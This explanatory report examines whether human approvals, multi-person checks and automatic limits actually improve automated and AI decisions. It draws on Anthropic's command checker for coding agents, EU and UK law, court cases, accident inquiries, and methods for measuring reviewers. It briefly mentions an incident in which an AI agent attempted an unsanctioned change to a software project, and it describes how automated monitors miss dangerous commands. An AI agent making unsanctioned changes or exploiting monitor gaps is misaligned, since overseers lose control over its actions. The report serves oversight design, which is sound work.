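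Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that demand more thought. Their position paper does not test its proposals together, and the evidence for some of them is mixed. One proposal is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, but this did not protect doctors in the heart-sound trial. The behavioralengineer newsletter calls it the cheapest change in one redesigned review process but does not report whether reviewers then caught more errors.

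Anthropic's position lies between these two. It made automatic checking the default for many users but still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems, because the check can fail. In the March article, Anthropic calls switching to the check "arguably a regression" for someone who really examines every action. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checking is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

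Anthropic also opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions. But the usage records support its argument for routine commands, since so many users remove the approval prompts themselves.

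For those commands, the evidence for automatic limits is stronger than the evidence for human review. People have a clearer advantage when the decision depends on what they wanted, because the automatic check failed most often by misjudging what the user had consented to. A user knows better than any program whether they meant to delete branches their colleagues use. But if the prompt shows only the command, the user has to work out that it would delete those branches.

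It also matters whether the human reviewer or the automatic check makes the final decision. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 of the dangerous commands that the automatic check blocked. If they had been able to override the check and had made the same choices, all 800 would have gone through. A warning that the check had blocked a command would probably have made testers more careful, but they would have had to be very careful to avoid weakening the protection.

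Claude Code is designed to make some exceptions inconvenient. Its automatic check is meant never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This resembles the prescribing block in Pennsylvania and could cause the same kind of harm if someone urgently needed the exception.

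## Legal rules, court rulings and accident inquiries

The law prevents some organisations from choosing freely between human approvals and automatic limits. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many programs that help public authorities decide who receives benefits. Data protection law gives people certain rights when a program makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. Lawmakers and judges therefore have to define what counts as real oversight. Accident investigators face a similar problem when they ask why people with the authority to prevent a disaster did not.

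### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The main rules are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of that article as it stood in July 2026. They apply first to the provider, the company that develops a system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

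- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

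These rules cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, in particular power and knowledge, but they do not mention the overseer's motives or set a response time. An official at the benefits office could have all five abilities and still correct an error too late because two colleagues also had to sign. A court might nevertheless decide that the office had broken the law, since nobody can oversee a system effectively if they always correct its errors too late. That reading of the article is sensible, but it depends on the single word "effectively".

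Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, apart from a special rule for biometric systems. An overseer may watch the system and step in when necessary. Anthropic's objection to laws that would require human approval of every action therefore does not apply to most of the Act.

The article also deals mainly with what overseers are able to do, which is easier to require than successful oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias well enough. Skitka's flight simulations suggest that awareness of the bias alone gives limited protection against it.

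Proving that an overseer could have changed the outcome is also difficult. Royce Priem, commenting in an online discussion started by Phiri (2026), *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, observes that the power to override assumes there is still time to intervene. Priem thinks, as a practitioner's impression rather than a survey finding, that most software can show that somebody overrode a recommendation, but far less can show that the action was still reversible at that moment. An organisation that does not record the system's state when the person acts may be unable to reconstruct it later.

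None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those for biometric identification or benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

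Many existing systems have longer to comply. The rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly, and its provider may keep selling new units of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefits office that installs a program in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

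Organisations also have little official guidance on what to prepare. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers which systems are high-risk and leaves the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority.

### Two people to confirm an identity

The special rule concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system compares features such as faces with a database to find out who somebody is. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could remove the rule from many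 of the cases where a false match does the most harm, such as arrests.

The rule creates two approval stages, and no one may act on the match until both people have confirmed it. Slow reviewers therefore cannot cause a wrongful arrest by missing a deadline, although they may let a correctly identified person walk away.

It is less certain whether the two checks must be independent. "Separately" could mean that neither person knows the other's answer, or only that each performs their own check. The Act's explanatory recitals, which guide courts but are not binding on their own, support an undemanding reading. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the two people may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and automatically recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

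Two confirmations in a log are like two signatures on a hospital drug chart, which seldom meant that the second nurse had checked independently. A log could provide better evidence of an independent check if it also recorded whether the second person had seen the first person's answer, but the recital does not call for this.

Suppose a camera system at a railway station produces 100 matches, of which 90 are false. If one reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of the false matches, 27 innocent people are stopped. If two independent reviewers with the same error rate must both confirm a match, about eight are stopped. If the second reviewer's errors are highly dependent on the first's, as the nuclear handbook defines it, about 18 are stopped, but the log contains the same two entries as it would with independent reviewers.

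Two reviewers who never speak to each other may still make the same mistake, because both start from the system's proposed match and can be misled by the same resemblance between two faces. A deployer could reduce this shared influence by showing each reviewer several candidates without revealing which one the system ranked first, which Article 14 allows but does not require.

The rule also sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on the number of matches a reviewer handles in an hour, and the recital's wording on delay favours quick reviews. The requirements for competence and authority still have some value, because a deployer would break the rule by giving the second check to an untrained assistant, or to someone not allowed to reject a match, even if both people clicked "confirm".

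### When a reviewer counts as involved

Courts have had more practice with an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but these come with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, for example, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

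Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that an organisation could not avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies a program's results without influencing them does not count as real human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

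The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber in April 2023. The company had deactivated drivers' accounts after concluding that the drivers had committed fraud. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), Uber told the lower court that an "Operational Risk team" made these decisions. The lower court accepted that people had been sufficiently involved. On appeal, the drivers again argued that the decisions had been automated.

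Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the appeal court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and found the human reviews only symbolic. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that there had been no personal contact with the drivers, who lost a significant part of their income. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber had described the drivers' deactivations as final.

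The existence of a review team did not settle the case, because the judges also wanted to know what difference its work could make. This is close to the distinction between formal and functional oversight. A meaningful review might include talking to the driver, who may be able to explain a strange route or a cancelled trip that looks like fraud in the data.

The judges still had to rely on the parties' evidence, and they did not test how many false accusations the team caught. The quality of a company's records could therefore decide such a case, whether its reviewers were careful or careless. Figures showing that reviewers rarely overrule a system would not necessarily show carelessness, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system will seldom have a reason to overrule it. This is a problem for the suggestion by Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*,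 that reviewers should overrule a system often enough to prove that they can.

A finding that a decision was automated can have large consequences. In April 2021, a court ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended the case, so the ruling doesn't show how a court would assess a reviewer's work.

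In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that cooperated in the case, explains that Uber's systems blocked drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. Uber has appealed and, according to Hennis, says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

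The temporary blocks complicate the advice to pause first and review later. A pause at the benefits office protects the household because payments continue, but a pause at Uber stops the driver from earning until somebody looks at the case. The best default depends on whom the pause harms, and an organisation that isn't harmed may be slow to end it.

### When the score comes from another company

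In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the program and the human decision-maker belonged to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, but the agency would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

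Staff at a lender can formally approve or reject a loan whatever credit score SCHUFA gives the applicant. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, although a good one did not guarantee a loan. The Court of Justice decided that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges were concerned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender could not.

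To judge human influence, the Amsterdam judges considered the quality of the review, while the Court of Justice relied on how closely refusals followed the score. The second kind of evidence is easier to obtain, because it requires only the scores and the final decisions. But it is also easier to misread, because a lender's staff might investigate every poor score thoroughly and still usually agree with it.

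The SCHUFA ruling nevertheless makes it harder to avoid data protection duties by adding a formal approval. If the benefits office bought its list of payments to stop from a contractor and its officials almost always signed it, the contractor's calculation could itself count as the decision. Requiring three more signatures would not change that unless the officials began to rely on something besides the list.

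### A different incentive in Britain

New rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

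The larger change is that organisations may now make many more significant decisions automatically. They must tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. A company therefore has less reason to employ somebody just to click "approve", because it can admit that a decision is automated and provide these safeguards instead.

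Human review on request is more honest than symbolic review, but it may come later. A household whose payments stop on Friday can ask for a person to look at the case on Monday, and may win, but it has spent the weekend without money. The safeguard works well when the organisation can easily reverse a refusal, but poorly when the refusal does immediate harm. It also requires the person affected to know that something is wrong and have the energy to complain.

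The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already set out what it expects of reviewers in AI guidance written under the earlier rules. Reviewers should play an active part, weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and consider other relevant factors. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and applying recommendations routinely is not enough. This standard would rule out most of the rubber-stamping found in earlier experiments, but organisations still have to work out how many cases one person can weigh up in an hour.

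### The EDPS's conditions for effective oversight

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS adopts the four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. It mainly adds that employers and developers are responsible for creating these conditions, so that the whole burden does not fall on the reviewer. The paper offers no legal interpretation, and an organisation that ignores it does not automatically break the law.

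The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers enough time for the kind of judgment they are asked to make. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. The EDPS also wants reviewers to be able to override a system without fear of consequences, to receive training that includes examples of its failures, and to undergo regular external audits. It wants organisations to respond to errors by looking for faults in the whole arrangement instead of blaming the last person who handled the case.

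Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates why employees' intention to review decisions properly depends on their employer. Between 2016 and 2019, an automated system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), employees were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices and could in theory overrule them. Many processed the notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number they issued. Adding another employee with the same targets would probably have achieved little.

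The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre that supports this concern. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. Two reviewers with the same employer may therefore have the same reason to miss an error, even if neither knows what the other decided.

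For important decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests a "four-eyes" check by two people. It considers sequential checks, in which the first person's judgment primes the second, suitable when there is time for reflection. It considers simultaneous, independent checks better for fast, safety-critical work. The EU AI Act's rule on biometric identification allows both.

The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. This fits the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. It would also be useful at the design stage, because a manager who assumes that nobody will catch the system's errors is more likely to test it properly before using it.

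### Columbia and the requests for images

Courts usually hear about a decision from the two sides of a dispute, while accident investigators can interview everyone involved, read their messages and reconstruct events hour by hour. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did this after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and published its main report in August 2003.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. The US Defense Department had equipment that might have photographed the wing in orbit. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through a hole and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

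The Board identified three requests for images during the flight. The first came from the head of the group that analysed launch photographs. After the team assessing the damage decided that it needed images, one of its leaders requested them through the engineering department rather than the mission managers. Another manager separately contacted the Defense Department, which began to act on the request. The chair of the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, then tried to find out who required the images. The chair found nobody with a formal requirement and had the request cancelled without asking the damage team directly.

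The engineers heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for images, which was hard to show because they needed the images to find out how serious the damage was. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, although NASA normally expected people to prove that it was safe. While they waited, the mission continued as planned by default.

The Mission Management Team met only five times during the 16-day flight, although the rules required daily meetings. When the engineers completed their analysis, another official summarised it for the managers and left out much of the engineers' uncertainty. At each step up the chain, the people receiving the information had more authority but knew less about the problem.

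But the route of the requests was only one cause. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see such strikes as a maintenance problem. Some doubted that the images would be clear enough to help, or believed that nobody could repair serious damage in orbit. The Board traced some of these attitudes to years of budget and schedule pressure. A manager with the same beliefs might have refused a request that came through the right channel. The engineers' software also gave them an unreliable estimate, because the piece of foam was much larger than those in the tests on which the software was based.

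Images would not have guaranteed the crew's survival either. At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done had it recognised the damage early in the flight. It concluded that the shuttle Atlantis might have been ready to launch on a rescue mission by 10 February, five days before the crew's supplies would have run out. The plan was risky and left no room for serious setbacks. On those assumptions, a week's delay in getting permission to take images would have ended the chance of a rescue before anyone could decide to attempt one.

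Launching Atlantis would have endangered another crew, so it deserved the agreement of several senior people. But the engineers also needed support from managers who did not understand why they wanted a picture, even though taking one would have endangered nobody and cost comparatively little. The most useful lesson is that an organisation can often let the people investigating a problem gather evidence on their own authority, and keep its approval chain for the action that follows. Although Columbia's engineers were not supervising an AI, it would be sensible to give the same freedom to staff who want to inspect an AI system's logs or run an extra test before a release.

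### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies objects and can shoot them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt.

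In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

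The crew had formal authority over the launch but lacked the time and information to use it well. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and the training covered threats in general without concentrating on the weapons Iraq had or on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had an incomplete picture of the surrounding airspace.

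Several causes of the accident did not involve human approval. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Correcting either problem could have prevented the accident, even if the same crew had still had only one minute to decide. The inquiry therefore does not estimate how many lives a longer review would have saved.

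A 2005 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It described a largely automatic operating procedure, with operators trained to trust the software. That procedure might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot had only nine engagements with ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real threats.

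The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and better shared information about the airspace. Operators need that information to use the control well. Requiring a second member of the same crew to approve each launch would have used up part of the minute without revealing that the object was a Tornado. A quick check by someone who could see the allied flight plans might have been worth the time. But no approval rule could have made waiting safe in every case, because a crew that holds fire against a real missile may die.

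Patriot is a closer parallel to AI oversight than Columbia is, because people had to judge a machine's classification before it led to action. But Patriot's short deadline came from the speed of real weapons. The operator of a program that blocks bank accounts or stops benefits can usually give reviewers more time by changing what happens by default.

### Why failures dominate the record

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an incident report that includes a case where a human reviewer stopped an unsanctioned change to a software project.

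A single case can show that something is possible. The Columbia accident shows that a demanding approval process does not always err on the side of safety, and one successful refusal is enough to show that human review can work. A detailed case can also reveal a sequence of events that researchers can look for elsewhere. But they would have to compare many similar decisions to learn how often that sequence occurs, or whether an organisation would have done better with one fewer approval stage.

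Failures are over-represented because they attract investigation. A crash leads to an inquiry and an unfair dismissal may lead to a lawsuit, while a refused proposal usually produces at most an email. It is often unclear whether a refusal prevented any harm, because the rejected action never took place. The reviewer's employer may also prefer not to disclose how close it came to an accident.

Selective reporting can make reviewers look much less effective than they are. Suppose reviewers stop 950 of 1,000 dangerous actions, and published reports cover half of the 50 failures but only one in 100 of the successes. Readers would then see 25 reports of failures and about ten of successes. They might conclude that reviewers usually fail, although these reviewers caught 95 per cent of the dangerous actions.

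Hindsight also distorts the details. Columbia's investigators knew which foam strike had destroyed the shuttle, while its managers remembered many strikes that had done little harm. Warnings that look obvious in a report may have been hard to pick out among the day's other messages. To judge fairly whether managers ignored too many warnings, investigators would need to know how many similar warnings turned out to be false, and few inquiries collect that information.

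## How to measure whether human judgment changes outcomes

An organisation handles many ordinary cases in which nothing goes wrong, so it can collect information that accident inquiries usually lack. The override rate and the approval rate (the share of cases that reviewers let through) do not show whether reviewers improve decisions. They are the easiest figures to collect, because software can count them automatically, and managers can easily explain them to a regulator.

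### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose three reviewers each approve 97 per cent of 1,000 proposals. The next table shows how much they could still differ.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals received | Bad proposals refused | Good proposals refused | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good proposals | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, with poor proposals | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |

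To tell these reviewers apart, somebody has to re-examine a sample of the proposals they approved as well as the ones they refused.

An approval rate also leaves out any influence reviewers have before the final decision. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99 per cent of applications. In letters to Congress, its presiding judge, Walton (2013), explained that this figure did not reflect the court's influence on applications before it ruled on them.

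The government normally sends the court a proposed application at least a week before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the proposal, often telephones the government's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then tell the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add information, change or drop its request, or ask for a hearing. The official statistics count only the final applications, so they miss every request that the government changed or dropped after learning that the judge would not approve it.

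The court began counting these changes in 2013. From July to September, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters before it, excluding corrections of typing errors. Counting only final refusals would not have shown this influence.

The new figure also has problems. Walton acknowledges that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it can require judgment. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, whom CIO quoted, considered the data practically useless without a better idea of what the changes were. According to Texas Public Radio (2013), the letters could be evidence of a court that pushes back, or of one whose staff cooperate closely with the government's lawyers.

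The 24.4 per cent also combines changes to the information in an application with changes to the powers the court granted. If a judge asks for another page of justification and then grants everything, the application counts as changed even though the surveillance is the same. Government lawyers who expect cuts may also ask for more than they need at first.

A company could count changes to an AI agent's plans in the same way. It would keep the first and final versions of each plan and separate changes in wording from changes in what the agent may do. A user who tells the agent to leave the shared server alone, and then approves the revised plan, has changed the outcome even though the log records only an approval. But an agent can easily produce poor first drafts, so frequent changes may reflect those drafts more than careful review.

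### When overrides add errors

A high override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 40 are wrong, and reviewers override 50.

| | Machine was wrong | Machine was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Reviewers accept | 28 | 922 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

If each case has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong decision corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. The reviewers correct 12 errors and add 38, so errors rise from 40 to 66. Yet their override rate is 5 per cent, close to the machine's 4 per cent error rate, and would probably reassure an auditor.

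These reviewers have some skill. Of the 50 decisions they overrode, 12 were wrong, compared with about two in a random 50. But overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are correct, and these fall short because the machine is right so often that a reviewer who disagrees with it is usually mistaken.

However, these reviewers still do more good than harm if leaving a wrong decision in place is more than about 3.2 times (38 divided by 12) as bad as overturning a right one. At the benefits office, a family losing its income could easily be that much worse than an overpayment.

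Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects errors and leaves good output alone, so that human and machine together can do better than either alone. The reviewers in the table detect some errors but fall well short of synergy, as did most judges in the bail study.

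The table's figures are hard to obtain because someone has to find the wrong decisions, including those the reviewers accepted. A random sample of 200 accepted decisions would contain about six of the 28 missed errors. The organisation could conclude from those six only that the reviewers had missed between about 10 and 60 errors in total.

### Planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors, because it then knows the right answers in advance. The best-established example is airport security, where software adds fake images of threats to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Cymek explains that this increases the detection of real threats, because people often miss things they rarely find. The airport can also use the fake images to test its screeners.

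Frequent planted errors keep reviewers alert as well as measuring how many errors they catch, so the catch rate will probably fall if the planting stops. An organisation should therefore keep planting errors at a steady rate instead of testing its staff once and relying on the result.

An organisation that plants errors to test its reviewers needs to record which ones each reviewer catches and how many sound cases each reviewer refuses. Otherwise, someone who refuses nearly everything would appear to perform very well. The organisation can also use these records to estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors (70%) in a month and also catch 84 real ones, there were probably about 120 real errors, of which they missed about 36.

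The main weakness of this method, especially for AI, is that the estimate is correct only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Airport screeners look for fairly familiar kinds of objects, but an AI system can make mistakes that nobody has thought of planting. If a caseworker once noticed yearly earnings recorded as monthly, the benefits office could plant cases with that mistake. A high catch rate on those cases would show little about mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

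Reviewers may also recognise planted cases, for example because an invented household has no payment history. Small tests give imprecise results. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 60 per cent, an office would need about 360 planted errors before the change and 360 after it.

Planted errors must do no harm even if a reviewer approves them. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the dangerous commands existed only as text on the screen. The benefits office could program its payment software to discard planted cases after the last signature.

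Errors planted at the start of an approval chain test all its stages together, but each later reviewer sees only what the earlier ones missed. To test the lawyer at the benefits office separately, somebody would have to give the lawyer cases that contain planted errors and appear to have been signed by the other two officials. The office could then compare the lawyer's catch rate on these cases with the rate on unsigned ones to learn how much the signatures reduce the lawyer's checking.

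### Interventions that take effect in time

An organisation should also measure the share of interventions that take effect within the intervention window. For each case, it needs to know when the first sign of a problem appeared, when the reviewer decided, when the decision took effect and when the action became irreversible.

Records of objections omit errors that officials notice but don't object to. Suppose the benefits office records 40 objections in a month, of which 30 take effect before the payments stop. It could report that 75 per cent of its interventions were in time. But if officials noticed another 20 wrongful stoppages after the deadline and saw no point in objecting, they corrected only half of the 60 errors they noticed. The office would have to ask officials to also record errors they notice after the deadline.

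Managers can also make the figure look better by starting the clock late, such as when an official opens the file. This leaves out the time the file spent in the queue, which may be most of the delay. Even if they include that time, the figure covers only errors that somebody noticed, and a mistaken objection counts as a success if it arrives in time.

The office could avoid most of these problems by letting each planted error run through the whole process and counting the share that officials catch and correct before the deadline. This test measures functional influence directly, even if the hardest errors take longest to confirm. It could also provide evidence in cases where, as Zhu and Cai warn, people mistake an available takeover button for effective control.

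### Judgments made before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same conclusion independently or may just be following the machine. An organisation can distinguish the two by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the recommendation. In the heart-sound trial, this let the researchers see that the doctors' unaided judgment had held up while their final answers got worse, although it did not prevent the decline.

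Suppose two reviewers each choose their own answers in 100 cases before seeing the recommendations, and each then accepts 97 of the recommendations. The first had already chosen the recommended answer in 94 cases and switched to it in three of the other six. The second had already chosen it in only 70 cases and switched to it in 27 of the other 30. The second reviewer's approvals are much weaker evidence that the recommendations were sound.

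If the machine was right in 25 of those 27 cases, the reviewer was wise to give way. The organisation therefore also has to find out who was right in at least a sample of the disagreements. It should check some agreements too, because a person and a machine can make the same mistake.

Reviewers who know that the machine's answer is coming may enter a careless guess, which would make them look more dependent on the machine than they are. Recording an answer first also takes time and may change how people review. An organisation can limit both effects by asking for a first answer in a random 5 per cent of cases. The method does not suit every task. It works when an official decides whether a household qualifies for a payment, because the official can do that without help. It does not work when a programmer reviews an AI agent's plan, because many plans would be acceptable and the programmer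 cannot write down in advance which one the agent should propose.

### Random assignment to more or fewer stages

An organisation can test whether an approval stage makes a difference by randomly assigning cases to more or fewer stages and comparing the final outcomes. It has to look equally hard for errors in both groups, and it should also count the good decisions that reviewers blocked and the time reviewers spent. This is the most direct test because it includes effects that nobody thought to measure separately.

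The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. An organisation would need almost 1,200 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reviewers raise the share of wrong decisions from 4 to 6.6 per cent, as in the example above. If the harm occurs once in 1,000 cases and the extra stage halves that rate, the organisation would need about 47,000 cases in each group.

A trial can also give the wrong answer if it sends only some cases through the extra stage, because the queue there will be shorter than if every case went through it. In the queueing model of the benefits office, with nine cases an hour, sending a random half of them to a second official would cut the time at that stage from an hour to 11 minutes. In the trial, two stages would prevent about 76 per cent of wrongful stoppages, compared with 61 per cent for one stage. But if the office sent every case to the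 second official, it would prevent only 54 per cent. The office could avoid this mistake by assigning whole weeks or whole offices to each arrangement, although the trial would need to run longer.

Officials and caseworkers also need to know which arrangement applies to each case. If the first official cannot tell whether a colleague will check a case, any loss of effort will affect both groups and the trial will not detect it. The trial will also fail to detect deterrence if caseworkers do not know how many people will read a proposal, because they will prepare every proposal with the same care.

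### A single number for human influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to express a person's influence as one number. They call it causal responsibility and apply it to decisions about autonomous weapons. It is the uncertainty left in the outcome once the machine's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty in the outcome:

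causal responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Y is the machine's output and Z is the outcome. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain result has zero. The value is 0 if reviewers always follow the machine, because knowing its output is then enough to predict the outcome, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict the outcome.

Suppose a machine recommends approval and refusal equally often, and reviewers depart from 3 per cent of each kind of recommendation. The outcomes then also split evenly, so the total uncertainty is one bit. The uncertainty that remains is

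−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits,

which gives a value of about 0.19. This is much more than 3 per cent because entropy reflects how hard the departures are to predict, not just how many there are.

The value does not depend on whether the overrides are correct. Suppose again that 40 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. One reviewer overrides 30 of the wrong ones, which leaves 10 errors. Another overrides 30 decisions at random, which leaves about 68 errors on average. If both spread their overrides evenly over the two kinds of recommendation, both score 0.19. A reviewer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for every case would score 1. A reviewer who examined every case and rightly agreed with the machine each time would score 0.

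Reviewers' influence has to be judged together with the quality of the decisions. If their measured influence is high but they add errors, they are using it badly. If it is low and there are few errors, the machine may rarely need correcting. The organisation would then have to plant errors to learn whether the reviewers would notice if the machine started making more.

Values from different systems are also hard to compare. If 95 per cent of recommendations are approvals and reviewers still depart from 3 per cent of each kind, the value rises from 0.19 to about 0.50, because the outcomes are more predictable even before the recommendation is known.

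Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time. It also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently and that the analyst knows how each behaves. An organisation can partly allow for time by recording what happened, rather than what the reviewer decided, as the outcome. If half of the departures in the evenly split example come too late to take effect, only 1.5 per cent of outcomes differ from the recommendation, and the value falls from 0.19 to 0.11. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the model, leaves more complex kinds of automation and interaction to future research.

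### Measuring attention

It can take months to learn whether a decision was right, so managers may prefer to measure how closely reviewers look at each case. Software can record how long a reviewer keeps a case open, which documents they read and whether they comment. These records are most useful for showing that a review could not have happened, such as when somebody approves a 40-page file in five seconds. A long review is weaker evidence that the reviewer was careful. In the experiment with a circuit-board robot, people who checked the robot's work searched for as long as people working alone but missed more defects.

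Asking people about the case is a better test, because answering a question about it is harder than leaving a file open. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who supervise AI agents lose situation awareness, meaning they stop noticing and understanding the relevant facts. A company could occasionally pause an agent and ask its supervisor what the agent has just done and why. This would interrupt the work, and a supervisor could answer correctly without seeing that the action was a mistake.

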